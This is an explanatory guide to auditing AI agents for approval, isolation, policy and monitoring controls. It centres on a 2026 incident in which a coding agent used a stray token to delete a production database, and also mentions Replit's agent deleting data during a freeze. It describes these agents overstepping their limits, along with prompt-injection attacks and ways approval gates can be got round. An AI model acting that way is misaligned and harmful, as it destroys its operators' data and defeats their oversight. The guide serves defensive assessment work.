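# Finding missing approvals, isolation, monitoring and policy controls in deployed AI systems

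## The four controls and an incident in which they were missing

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is done or it needs a person. Organisations now let agents send messages, change records, run code and spend money. An accounts-payable agent, for instance, may read suppliers' email and pay their invoices. A chatbot only produces an answer, so a person usually has to act on its mistake before it does harm, but an agent can act on its own mistake directly.

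Four controls limit the damage an AI agent can do. Human approval makes an action wait until an authorised person accepts it. Isolation restricts which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach. Enforced policy allows or blocks each action according to a rule, whatever the model outputs. Monitoring tracks what the agent does and depends on records that somebody can check later.

### One action, from input to record

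Suppose an employee asks an agent to file a hotel receipt, a task similar to an example Anthropic uses. The request goes first to the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls. The input includes standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the employee's request, and the contents of the receipt.

The model replies with text. Some of it is for the employee to read, and some may be a tool call, which is a request to run a function, such as "submit expense, hotel, €180". The request has no effect in the outside world unless the harness, which reads it and can refuse it, carries it out. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, places the harness between the model's output and any external effect, and distinguishes it from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases the agent works on.

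To carry out the call, the harness needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that identifies the caller to another system and determines what the caller may do. The expenses system (the target) receives a request with a valid credential and does what that credential permits, without access to the model or the employee's original words. The harness and the target each record the call if somebody has configured them to. The result then goes back into the model's input and the loop continues.

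| Point on the path | Controls that act there |
|---|---|
| Input | Isolation, by limiting which files, mailboxes and web pages can supply text |
| Model | None; training and instructions influence the output and guarantee nothing |
| Harness | Approval, by holding the call for a person; policy, by refusing a call that breaks a rule; isolation, by confining any program the call starts |
| Credential | Policy, by granting only the rights the task needs; isolation, by keeping other credentials out of reach |
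| Target system | Policy and approval again, in the target's own code, along with any delay before the action becomes final |
| Record | Monitoring, during the action or after it |

Isolation and approval are easy to confuse. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish them by what the agent can touch (isolation) and when it must ask permission (approval). A system may have one without the other, as when an agent asks before every payment but can access all the company's files, or works in a sealed environment and never asks permission.

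An attacker can also use the receipt to manipulate the model. The receipt enters the same input as the employee's request, so if it contains a line directing the refund to a different bank account, the model may follow that line. This is called prompt injection, in which text the model reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells a mail-reading agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and acknowledges that its several layers of defence are no guarantee. The resulting tool call may not show whether it came from the employee's request, an attacker's instruction or the model's own error, so later controls have to work in all three cases.

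### Four kinds of gap

A control gap is a difference between a required control and what the running system does. The requirement may come from official guidance, a contract or the company's own rules. There are four kinds of gap, and they need different repairs.

A control is absent when it does not exist. For example, in August 2026 a customer of the hosting company Railway, posting as dimau, asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a token that would let an agent read the live system but not change it. According to the reply, Railway has no such token.

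A partial control covers some routes but not others. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run shell commands in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, the sandbox's file limits apply to those commands but not to Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, which has separate rules. An administrator who blocks a folder only in the sandbox has not blocked the built-in tool from reading it.

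An ineffective control is one that is in place but fails to do its job. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to the live system. Fortune (2025) reported this based on posts by the user, Jason Lemkin.

An unproven control may work, but nobody has evidence that it does, and a test may be the only repair needed. For example, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, Railway's guide for its database customers, calls a backup that you have never restored "unverified".

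### Why an instruction is not an enforced control

Lemkin complained that Replit's tool "ignores all orders", which suggests that the freeze was only an instruction to the model and that no code enforced it.

A model's output depends on everything in its input. An instruction is one part of that input, along with the task, error messages, file contents and any text an outsider has managed to insert, so it only changes how likely each output is. An enforced rule is applied by a program outside the model, which checks each tool call against the rule and refuses any that conflict with it. If a forbidden call would go through once the model outputs it, the company has an instruction rather than an enforced rule.

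The same words can describe an instruction in a prompt or a control enforced by code. Anthropic's account of the harness includes an instruction to the model never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. This could be a sentence in a prompt, or code that holds every submission until the user confirms it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces the permission rules, while instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

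Instructions are still worth writing because they can reduce bad decisions. Anthropic trains its models to pause in ambiguous situations, and reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. But even a better model needs controls to stop the bad decisions it still makes. Liu notes that failures such as mishandled credentials and repeated actions persisted in realistic tests as models grew stronger.

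Enforced rules can also fail to block harmful actions. In Claude Code, a rule written as `Bash(rm *)` blocks shell commands that start with `rm`, the usual Unix command for deleting files. It would not block a web request to delete a disk at a hosting company, and in April 2026 a request of that sort emptied a company's database.

### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent deleted its live production database. Most of the public information comes from two parties with an interest in the matter. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long, angry post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, responded the following Tuesday with a blog post by its engineer Mahmoud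 Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Crane says the agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was working on a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it hit a credential that did not match. It searched for a Railway token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send a single `volumeDelete` command to Railway's API. The command specified the ID of the storage volume that held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

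Crane wrote his post believing that the data was gone. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving at rental counters to collect cars with no booking on record, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Early reports that the data was lost rely on this post and are out of date. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, an ABC News report (Leib, 2026), Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper contacting Crane. Tom's Hardware (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back.

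The post drew millions of views, helped by what Crane called the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it returned several lines of self-reproach, including that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model generated this reply as a fitting continuation of a conversation that now contained the deletion and a demand for an explanation, and nothing ties the reply to the computation behind the original command. The rule that the reply quotes as broken does not fit the incident well, because it forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a disk at a hosting company is not a git command. Abdelwahab's version, in which the agent "decided" that deletion was a reasonable step, is also a guess. The command, the token's permissions and the API's response are firmer evidence, and Crane and Railway largely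 agree on them.

Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete any volume in the account. The missing control was least privilege, the principle of giving a system only the access its task needs and only for as long as it needs it. The two sides disagree about whose fault that was. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single environment of a single project, but conceded that the process of creating a token had not made the choice obvious.

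Crane seems to be wrong that tokens can't be limited to one environment, but right that they can't be limited to one kind of operation. Railway's *Public API* documentation, as of December 2026, lists tokens for an account, a workspace or one environment, and no way to restrict what kind of action they allow. (Third-party apps can request finer permissions through a separate login system.) A token limited to staging could not have affected the production volume. But as far as the documentation shows, a token created to manage domains in production could still have deleted the production database, so choosing the narrowest available token would have helped less than Railway implied in its reply.

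**Staging and production.** Railway offers separate environments so that an action in one does not affect another. That separation depends on the credential, because the holder of an account-wide token can delete either staging or production. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the API may treat the two the same.

PocketOS also had an isolation gap. The agent could read a file unrelated to its task and send commands from a developer's machine to Railway, the company that ran the live system. A sandbox that excluded the file would have prevented the incident. So would an egress control, which limits the outside addresses a system can send data to, if it had blocked Railway's API. Neither account mentions either control. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. A commenter in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*,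 was less forgiving and thought that anyone who keeps production keys out of random files should be fine.

Railway's delay on volume deletion was the clearest partial control in the case. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard, the website for human users, had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion through the API took effect at once, with no confirmation. Cooper called the API route a "legacy endpoint". Yet Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, in a copy from ten days before the incident, presents volume deletion as an ordinary operation and warns that it is permanent.

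Railway also had a recent example of the harm. In a 13 April post, *Postgress volume lost*, the customer antjanlaban (2026) reported using the same command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and picking the wrong one, which held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The customer described the error as their own and mentioned no agent, so the gap affected anyone with a token, not only agents.

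Approval was also missing on the agent's side, although it is harder to tell why. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. Neither he nor Railway explains why the guardrails did not stop this command. They may have been switched off, or they may not have detected that a web request was destructive. Crane proposes requiring a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His first suggestion, typing the volume's name, would not meet that requirement because an agent can type a name. His other suggestions, such as a text message to a person, are more likely to meet it, provided that the agent cannot read the message.

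Backups determine how much damage a failure of the four controls does, though they are not one of the four. Railway's standard backups are deleted along with the volume they copy, and in December 2026 its *Backups* page still warned, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." To Crane, the deletion appeared to have removed both the database and its recent backups. Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as a fire in a data centre, and Abdelwahab explains that the API call had only made the backups look unavailable.

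An infrastructure-level copy rescued PocketOS, but it is a weak safeguard. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Antjanlaban had asked for the same kind of copy eleven days earlier, and the employee answered that the deletion was permanent. When only the provider can restore a backup, recovery may depend on which of its staff the customer reaches.

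**Monitoring.** There is little about monitoring in the public accounts. Crane contacted Railway's executives within ten minutes, so somebody noticed the deletion quickly, but he does not mention whether he learned of it from an alert, a broken website or the agent's own output. An alert could hardly have stopped the deletion, because it took only nine seconds, which is too short for a person to read a message and revoke a token, and there was no earlier damage to raise suspicion.

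After an incident, logs would help establish who or what had acted. Railway's *Audit Logs* page lists three types of actor: a user, Railway's staff and Railway's automated system. An agent using a person's token would presumably appear as that person. Railway keeps these logs for 48 hours on its cheapest plans, 30 days on its professional plan and 18 months for large enterprises, so a customer on the cheapest plans who notices a problem three days later may have no log of it.

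Railway's repair was to extend the dashboard's 48-hour delay to the API, which it announced to customers in Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) on 1 May. It also delayed the deletion of the backups. The change gives alerts a purpose that they lacked in April, because a warning that arrives an hour late now leaves 47 hours in which to act on it. By August the company was emailing a restoration link when a deletion entered the queue, as its reply to meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, confirms. (Meirelon had seen the volumes still listed, concluded that the deletions had failed, and kept running them again.)

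The delay does not cover everything. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) describes the loss of a database in May. According to the forum reply, the 48-hour window applied to volumes a customer had deleted, but apparently not to ones the customer had wiped. The token that dimau wanted in August, which could read but not delete, still did not exist. The accepted answer recommended custom instructions requiring the agent to ask for permission first.

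## Listing what a system can do and which controls each action needs

PocketOS's coding agent could delete the company's production database, and apparently nobody there knew. An assessor tries to find such capabilities before an incident by listing the agents an organisation runs, what each can do, and which controls each action needs. Without that list, the assessor has nothing to compare the running system with and can't tell a missing control from one the company never needed.

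### Finding the agents that are running

A company's register of its agents lists only those that somebody remembered to enter. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends periodically reconciling the register with the agents that are actually live, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the register. An unregistered agent then stops working, which gives its owner a reason to come forward.

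Where nothing blocks unregistered agents, the assessor has to look for traces of them. An agent that uses an outside company's model will leave invoices from that company, keys for its service, or network traffic to its addresses. An agent whose model runs on the company's own machines leaves none of these, but the model needs unusually powerful hardware. The assessor can also check the places where agents run, such as scheduled jobs, cloud accounts and employees' laptops. Asking staff which tools act on their behalf also helps, provided nobody gets into trouble for answering.

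The best search probably starts with the systems an agent could damage. For each one, such as the bank, the accounting software or the production database, the assessor lists every account and token that can change something there and asks who or what uses it. At PocketOS, this would have turned up a token for managing web domains, and checking what else the token could do would have exposed the problem.

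Some agents are easy to overlook. The PocketOS agent was a feature of a code editor, and a survey of the company's "AI projects" might have left it out. Pilots also often go unregistered, although a pilot with a live credential can do as much harm as a finished product. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for heads of security, includes pilots in the inventory. Some agents also create further agents to handle parts of a task, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the people running the system cannot always see them.

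### What to record for each agent

OpenAI's checklist covers an accountable owner, the business purpose, the systems and data the agent can reach, and the actions it can take. To decide where controls belong, an assessor also needs to know what inputs the agent receives and what credentials it has.

Take an accounts-payable agent at an invented company. It handles 400 invoices in an eight-hour day. It reads suppliers' email, can change the bank details the company holds for them, pays up to €2,000 without approval, and pays up to €10,000 once a clerk approves. Its entry might look like this:

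| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, by name, and a named deputy |
| Purpose | Paying invoices for goods and services the company has already ordered |
| Inputs | Supplier email and attachments (anyone can write to the mailbox); purchase orders and supplier records (staff write these, and the agent can change the records) |
| Tools | Read a message; read a supplier record; change a supplier record; make a payment |
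| Credentials | One each for the mailbox, the supplier database and the payment system, plus any others on the machine where the agent runs |
| Reachable data | Suppliers' prices and bank details, and anything else people have sent to the mailbox |
| Possible effects | Money leaves the company; a supplier's record points to the wrong bank account; confidential data reaches an outsider |

Several of these fields are easy to fill in badly, for example by listing a department such as "Finance" as the owner. In guidance that Infosecurity Magazine reported in May, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told teams to work out before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. One person could do all five jobs in a small company, but each job needs a specific person whom others can reach while the agent is running.

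It is useful to record who can write to each input. Anyone could put an instruction in a supplier's email, but only an employee or someone who had already broken in could hide one in a purchase order.

Under tools, each action needs its own line, since a product's name alone tells the assessor very little. OpenAI points out that searching a service's tickets, changing its records, sending messages from it and administering it carry different risks. A tool that looks harmless on its own can also create a risk when combined with another. For example, if the company later lets the agent answer suppliers' questions by email, the agent could disclose any bank details it can read.

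PocketOS's own entry would probably have been wrong about credentials. A developer filling it in would have listed the access the company had deliberately given the agent for its work in staging, but the agent did the damage with a token it found in an unrelated file. The assessor therefore has to search for credentials in the files and settings the agent can read.

The entry should also name the model and the harness, with their versions, because two agents built on the same model can behave differently if their harnesses differ.

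The list of actions and controls goes out of date as the system changes. A connector that can only read today may gain a write action after an update, and OpenAI recommends keeping such actions blocked until their owner has reviewed them. It also recommends a fresh review whenever an agent gains tools, data, autonomy or a new place to run. A quick check is to compare each entry's date with that of the last change to the agent's tools. An entry older than that change is out of date.

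### How much damage an agent could do

A list of tools does not show which agents to worry about first. OpenAI's guide defines three measures for comparing agents. OpenAI sells agents and benefits when customers feel able to deploy them, but the definitions are useful, and a buyer can apply them to OpenAI's own products.

An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. For the accounts-payable agent, this includes the mailbox, the supplier records, the payment system and any bank account the payment system will send money to.

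A system's *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible after the company has enforced its security controls. A payment limit, for example, shrinks the blast radius without changing the reachable surface. Only enforced controls count, so an instruction in the prompt should not reduce the estimate at all. It seems sensible to treat an untested control the same way.

The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can bring about before another independent decision is required. It is the easiest of the measures to quantify, but the result depends heavily on what counts as an independent decision.

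The agent handles 400 invoices a day and can pay up to €2,000 on each, so the most it could send out is 400 × €2,000 = €800,000 a day. The list should record this daily total rather than the limit on a single payment, because nobody has to approve one payment before the agent makes the next.

The larger payments look safer, since a clerk accepts each of them. But suppose a forged email announces that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent updates the supplier's record. A genuine invoice for €10,000 then arrives from that supplier. The clerk sees a familiar name, the correct amount and a matching purchase order, and approves. If the approval screen omits the account number, the clerk has made a decision about the invoice and none about where the money goes. An attacker can divert approved payments as easily as unapproved ones, and the figure becomes 400 × €10,000 = €4 million a day. (This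 replaces the €800,000. The two don't add up, because they are the same 400 invoices.)

These figures are upper limits. A day with 400 invoices for exactly €10,000 is very unlikely, and a thief who diverts genuine invoices can take only what the company owes. If the average invoice is €1,500, 400 of them total €600,000.

The figures can also be too low. Four hundred invoices a day, or one every 72 seconds, is the agent's usual workload, and nothing in the description stops it from going faster. Unless the payment system enforces a maximum number of payments or a daily total, a manipulated agent could presumably keep paying until the account was empty or the bank intervened. The figures also assume that someone compares the payments with the invoices every evening. If that happens once a week, both figures are five times as large. The assessor should write down which of these numbers the software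 enforces and which only reflect usual practice.

Even a rough figure helps in choosing repairs. Adding the account number to the clerk's screen could bring the ceiling back down to €800,000, provided that clerks read it. Removing the agent's ability to change bank details does not depend on anyone's attention. The agent could still pay €800,000 wrongly, but the money would go to real suppliers, most of whom would return it. The payment system could also refuse to send more than a combined €5,000 a day to accounts added or changed in the past month. Ordinary payments would mostly go through as before, and a thief could take only €5,000 a day instead of millions, unless they waited a month after adding or changing an account.

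An action can have effects beyond the money it moves. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies for a person to send. Approval limits what the agent can send, but it does not undo the reading of a sensitive record or prevent disclosure by another route. Similarly, a payment limit does not stop the accounts-payable agent from reading or disclosing suppliers' bank details.

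### Matching each action to its controls

The Five Eyes agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. A prompt that tells the model to ask "if unsure" doesn't meet this requirement, though companies commonly count it as an approval gate.

A payment within the limits can still be the wrong kind of action. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Even if the supplier and the amount are acceptable, the renewal is outside the agent's task because it commits the company to a contract. A €1,500 renewal would pass every limit the accounts-payable agent has, so "agree to a new commitment" needs its own line in the list of actions.

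| Action | Controls it needs |
|---|---|
| Read supplier email | Isolation: access to this mailbox only. Policy: no email can authorise a payment or a change of details by itself |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Approval by a person who confirms the change through a phone number already on file. Policy: the agent can propose a change but cannot save it |
| Pay up to €2,000 | Policy: the payment system enforces the limit, a daily total and a match with a purchase order. Monitoring: an alert on unusual totals |
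| Pay more than €2,000 and up to €10,000 | Approval by a clerk who sees the account number. Policy: any later change to the payment cancels the approval |
| Pay more than €10,000 | Policy: the payment system refuses, and a person pays by another route |
| Agree to a new commitment, such as a renewal | Approval by someone with authority to sign. Policy: the payment system refuses a payment that matches no existing order |
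| Alter the record of its own actions | Isolation: no write access to the logs |

Every action also needs an audit record, a stored account complete enough to check against a rule later. The row on altering records follows the agencies' advice to isolate agents so that they cannot write to logs. The agencies also advise holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it.

We can tell without running a test that the invented company, as described, falls short of this table in at least two rows. Its agent can save a change of bank details by itself, and its clerks may not see the account number.

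A more basic objection is that the agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a system that might misdirect €4 million in a day hardly seems low-risk. One of the agencies' own cautionary scenarios involves a procurement agent that can approve payments. OpenAI, in contrast, treats processing an approved invoice as routine work for an agent, provided there are boundaries around it. A company that took the agencies literally would let the agent prepare payments but have people release all of them. A company that wanted to let the agent keep making payments without approval would have to argue that its controls had made the task low-risk, and that argument would depend on the maximum completed effect.

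### Where the requirements come from

A control may be called "required" because of a law, a contract, a standard, official advice or the company's own decision, and these have very different force.

The Five Eyes guidance carries weight because of the agencies behind it, but it consists of recommendations, and its disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice. Its best practices follow four stages (designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent), each marked with its intended readers. An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before introducing any agents, including least privilege, credentials that expire when a job ends, and an incident plan that staff regularly test. Security teams already know these measures, and a company that cannot apply them to ordinary software is probably not ready to apply them to an agent.

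The same agencies have since published more advice. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. On 20 August the UK's NCSC published practical recommendations after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC asks organisations to consider how much autonomy a system needs, if any, and to use sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. The NCSC says formal guidance will replace this interim advice, so an assessor who cites it should record the date.

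Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gives government bodies more detailed guidance, having added numbered statements on agents to the government's technical standard for AI. For example, AGT.3 covers decision points and approvals, AGT.7 covers tools, and AGT.8 covers monitoring. Reviewers can use these numbers to link a finding to an exact criterion. The agency also describes a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, in which the system runs by itself while people watch and intervene if necessary. That alone would not satisfy the Five Eyes agencies, which want approval before any high-impact action.

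ETSI EN 304 223, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The NCSC's May guidance links it to eight practices, including least privilege, temporary credentials, monitoring for unusual behaviour and planning for incidents. Companies normally follow such a standard by choice, but a customer can require it in a contract, and failing to meet it is then a breach.

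OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes lists of common risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models includes "excessive agency", and a separate list for 2026 covers agentic applications. The Five Eyes agencies warn that the 2025 list focuses on language models' weaknesses and may miss attacks specific to agents. Both lists help an assessor think of things to look for, but they are a poor basis for concluding that a company failed to meet a requirement, because a risk can have many acceptable remedies.

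The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. OpenAI's guide cites it, along with a NIST summary of the responses to a request for information about agent security. That summary is a step towards a standard and sets no requirements for organisations to comply with. For now, the Five Eyes agencies want organisations to align their agent controls with an older NIST document on "zero trust", an approach in which systems check each request, even from callers inside the network.

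| Source | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Law, but these duties do not apply yet |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Standard; binding where a contract or a rule adopts it |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Part of a technical standard for Australian government agencies |
| Five Eyes guidance, May 2026 | Official advice |
| NCSC advice, August 2026 | Official advice, explicitly interim |
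| OWASP lists, 2025 and 2026 | Community lists of risks |
| NIST's agent initiative | Standards work in progress |
| OpenAI | Advice from a company that sells agents |

A company's own rules belong at the top of the assessor's list. If its finance policy requires two people to approve any change of bank details, that rule already applies to the agent, and breaking it is a gap regardless of outside guidance.

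### Which dates in the AI Act now apply

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. But its duties take effect in stages, and the start dates of those most relevant here have just changed.

Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must build them to log events automatically and to let people oversee them effectively. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities.

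These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few days earlier. The regulation, which lawyers call the AI Omnibus, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it took effect on 27 July and that the duties now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. They apply to high-risk AI inside products such as machinery or medical devices from 2 August 2028, as the trade federation Leaseurope also reports. Checklists written before July still give the old deadline.

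Other parts of the Act are already in effect. By 2 December 2026, providers whose systems generate text, images, audio or video, and were on the market before August, had to meet the Act's transparency rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Those rules concern the labelling of AI-generated content and have little to do with the four controls.

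The accounts-payable agent may never come under Article 26. The stand-alone uses that the National Law Review lists as high-risk include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not paying a supplier's invoice. An agent that screened job applicants would fall under employment, even if it ran on the same model with the same tools. The Act classifies a system by what people use it for rather than by what it can do, which determines its maximum completed effect. An agent that could lose €4 million in a day can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, and a company that took its whole list of controls from the Act would miss it.

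### Turning a vague requirement into a test

"Ensure human oversight" is impossible to test as it stands, because almost any company can say that it does this and may produce an organisational chart as proof. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote before the postponement that a chart "is not an oversight control". It wanted to see a named reviewer, the decisions that person has authority to make, the triggers for intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

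For the accounts-payable agent, a first attempt at a testable version might be:

> No payment above €2,000 leaves the company's account until one of four named clerks has approved the amount, the supplier and the account number.

The assessor can test this statement in a test copy of the system by submitting an invoice for €2,001 and leaving it unapproved, trying to accept it with the agent's own credential, or changing the account number after a clerk has accepted the payment. If the statement is true, the payment will not go through in any of these cases. The evidence is the payment system's own record, because the agent's report that it was blocked is model output and could be wrong.

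Writing the rule out also exposes a gap that was hard to see when the requirement was just "human oversight". An agent could settle a €10,000 invoice in five payments of €2,000, and no clerk would see any of them. The rule therefore has to cover the total the agent pays on an invoice. A determined attacker would then split the invoice itself, so the rule probably needs to cover the total per supplier as well.

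A policy of keeping logs for six months likewise does not prove that the logs exist. IAPP observes that companies often cannot show that their retention policy covers the particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its records. To test this, a reviewer can pick a payment from five months ago and ask the responsible person for the invoice, the tool call, the name of the approver and the bank's response. A company whose only record was Railway's 30-day audit log would no longer have this evidence.

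"Apply least privilege" becomes a list of actions the agent's credential must not permit. The accounts-payable credential must not let the agent save a change to bank details, pay more than €10,000 or open another department's mailbox. The assessor tries each action with the credential, and the system should refuse it.

Some requirements use terms that no test can settle, such as Article 26's call for "competent" oversight. The assessor can propose a definition, for instance that each clerk has caught at least nine out of ten planted errors in a practice session, and ask the system's owner to accept it in writing before the assessment. People can then raise any objections to the standard before they know whether they have met it.

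### Who is responsible for which control

A company that uses an agent often does not control all of its parts. OpenAI's guide divides responsibilities by who runs the harness. When a company runs the agent on its own infrastructure, it manages the credentials, the access controls and the environment where the agent runs, while the model company supplies the model's answers and processes the data it receives. When a platform runs the agent, the platform's operator usually handles the security of the service and the separation between customers. The customer still decides who can start the agent, what data it can use, how much authority it has and when it needs approval.

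Systems that run partly on a platform and partly on the company's own servers cause the most confusion. For example, the accounts-payable agent might run on a platform but reach the supplier database through a connector on the company's server. According to OpenAI, the company is still responsible for the connector, even though a remote agent sends it the requests. An assessor who assumes the platform handles security would leave the connector untested.

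The official sources use different words for the parties. The Five Eyes agencies address developers, vendors and operators, while the AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A "model provider" in OpenAI's guide is not necessarily the provider of the whole system under the Act. If the invented company built its own agent on a rented model, it would be both developer and operator in the agencies' terms, and it could not blame a supplier for the missing approval screen. If the use were high-risk, the company would probably also be both provider and deployer under the Act.

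OpenAI also states that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this position because it sells agents, although the AI Act and the Five Eyes guidance also give the deploying organisation many duties. Under OpenAI's principles, the customer in the PocketOS case should have restricted the token and checked what it could do, and the platform should have enforced the restriction. But Railway offered no token that could manage domains without also being able to delete volumes. This division of responsibility leaves out cases where a supplier doesn't offer a necessary control. The customer then has to add a control of its own, get the supplier to change the product, or keep the agent away from that system.

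For each control, the inventory should name the party that operates it and list the evidence that party can supply. Logs are a good place to check this, because Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs only to the extent that they control them, and on a hosted platform they may control very few. If the platform's operator holds the record of tool calls and will not share it, the assessor should mark the control as unproven, even if the contract promises it.

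## Human approval before consequential actions

The accounts-payable agent should have to pass an approval gate, where an authorised person accepts the action, before it changes a supplier's bank details, pays more than €2,000, or agrees to a new commitment. Each gate has several parts, and an attacker can exploit the absence of any one of them, so a company can still lose money after building all three gates.

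### How a sound gate works

Suppose an email that appears to come from a supplier gives a new bank account number. The model outputs a tool call to save it in the supplier's record.

Code outside the model first has to classify the call. A simple rule can be based on the tool and its parameters, so that changing an account number needs approval and correcting a postal address does not. If the rule has no entry for a tool, the call should wait for a person, or every new connector will start out with no gate. The classification also has to depend on what the call will do, whatever its label. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that classifies the coding agent's actions and can block them. When the agent writes a script and then runs it, this classifier evaluates the script's contents. If a gate checked only the outer command, a person would be asked to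 approve "run a script", which could do almost anything.

The gate then holds the call, and the agent must have no other way to complete it. The agent's credential should let it propose a change of bank details but not save one. OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means inside the supplier database. If nobody answers, the request should lapse. If the gate instead let the call through after an hour, an attacker could get past it by sending the email at night, when nobody may be reviewing requests.

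The approver needs to see the exact effect of the action. OpenAI's guide calls for showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, rather than the name of a familiar service. For the bank-details change, the screen should show the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, the source of the request, and the unpaid invoices that would go to the new account. The gate should fill in this screen from the stored call, not from the model's summary, which may be wrong or shaped by the attacker. A persuasive summary could also lead the approver to a bad decision. Anthropic guards against the same risk in its classifier by removing the agent's own prose from the classifier's input.

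It also helps to mark any value the agent chose itself. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Most people would approve a prompt that read "Cancel job?", but they might hesitate if it also showed that the job belonged to a colleague.

Next, the gate checks who is approving. Approvers have to log in as themselves, hold the right role, and be someone other than the person who asked for the change. The agent's own credential must never count as approval. This check is easy to defeat by accident when an agent works inside an employee's browser, because it can click the employee's "approve" button.

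Each approval should cover one call, once, for a limited time. A common method is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the call's exact contents, and store it with the approver's name, an expiry time and a serial number that works only once. Just before saving the change, the database computes the hash again from the call it is about to carry out. If even one digit of the account number differs, the hashes don't match and the database rejects the call. The expiry time guards against the use of old approvals. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" to do things nobody would now permit.

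A fingerprint protects only what is in the call. Suppose a clerk approves "pay supplier 4417 €10,000", and the payment system looks up the supplier's account number when it sends the money. If the agent changes that number after the approval but before the payment, the call still matches its fingerprint and the money goes to a different account. The call that the clerk approves therefore has to include the account number.

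Once it has a valid approval, the gate should carry out the stored call itself, because a model told to try again might output a slightly different call. The record should show the request, what was on the approver's screen, who answered and when, and what the database did. It should also include refusals. The agencies list actions that reviewers denied among the incidents to examine first, and a string of refusals is a warning sign because a tired clerk may accept on the fourth attempt what they refused three times. With Anthropic's classifier, the agent stops and a person takes over after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If no person is present, the process ends.

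### Why a gate on the payment is not enough

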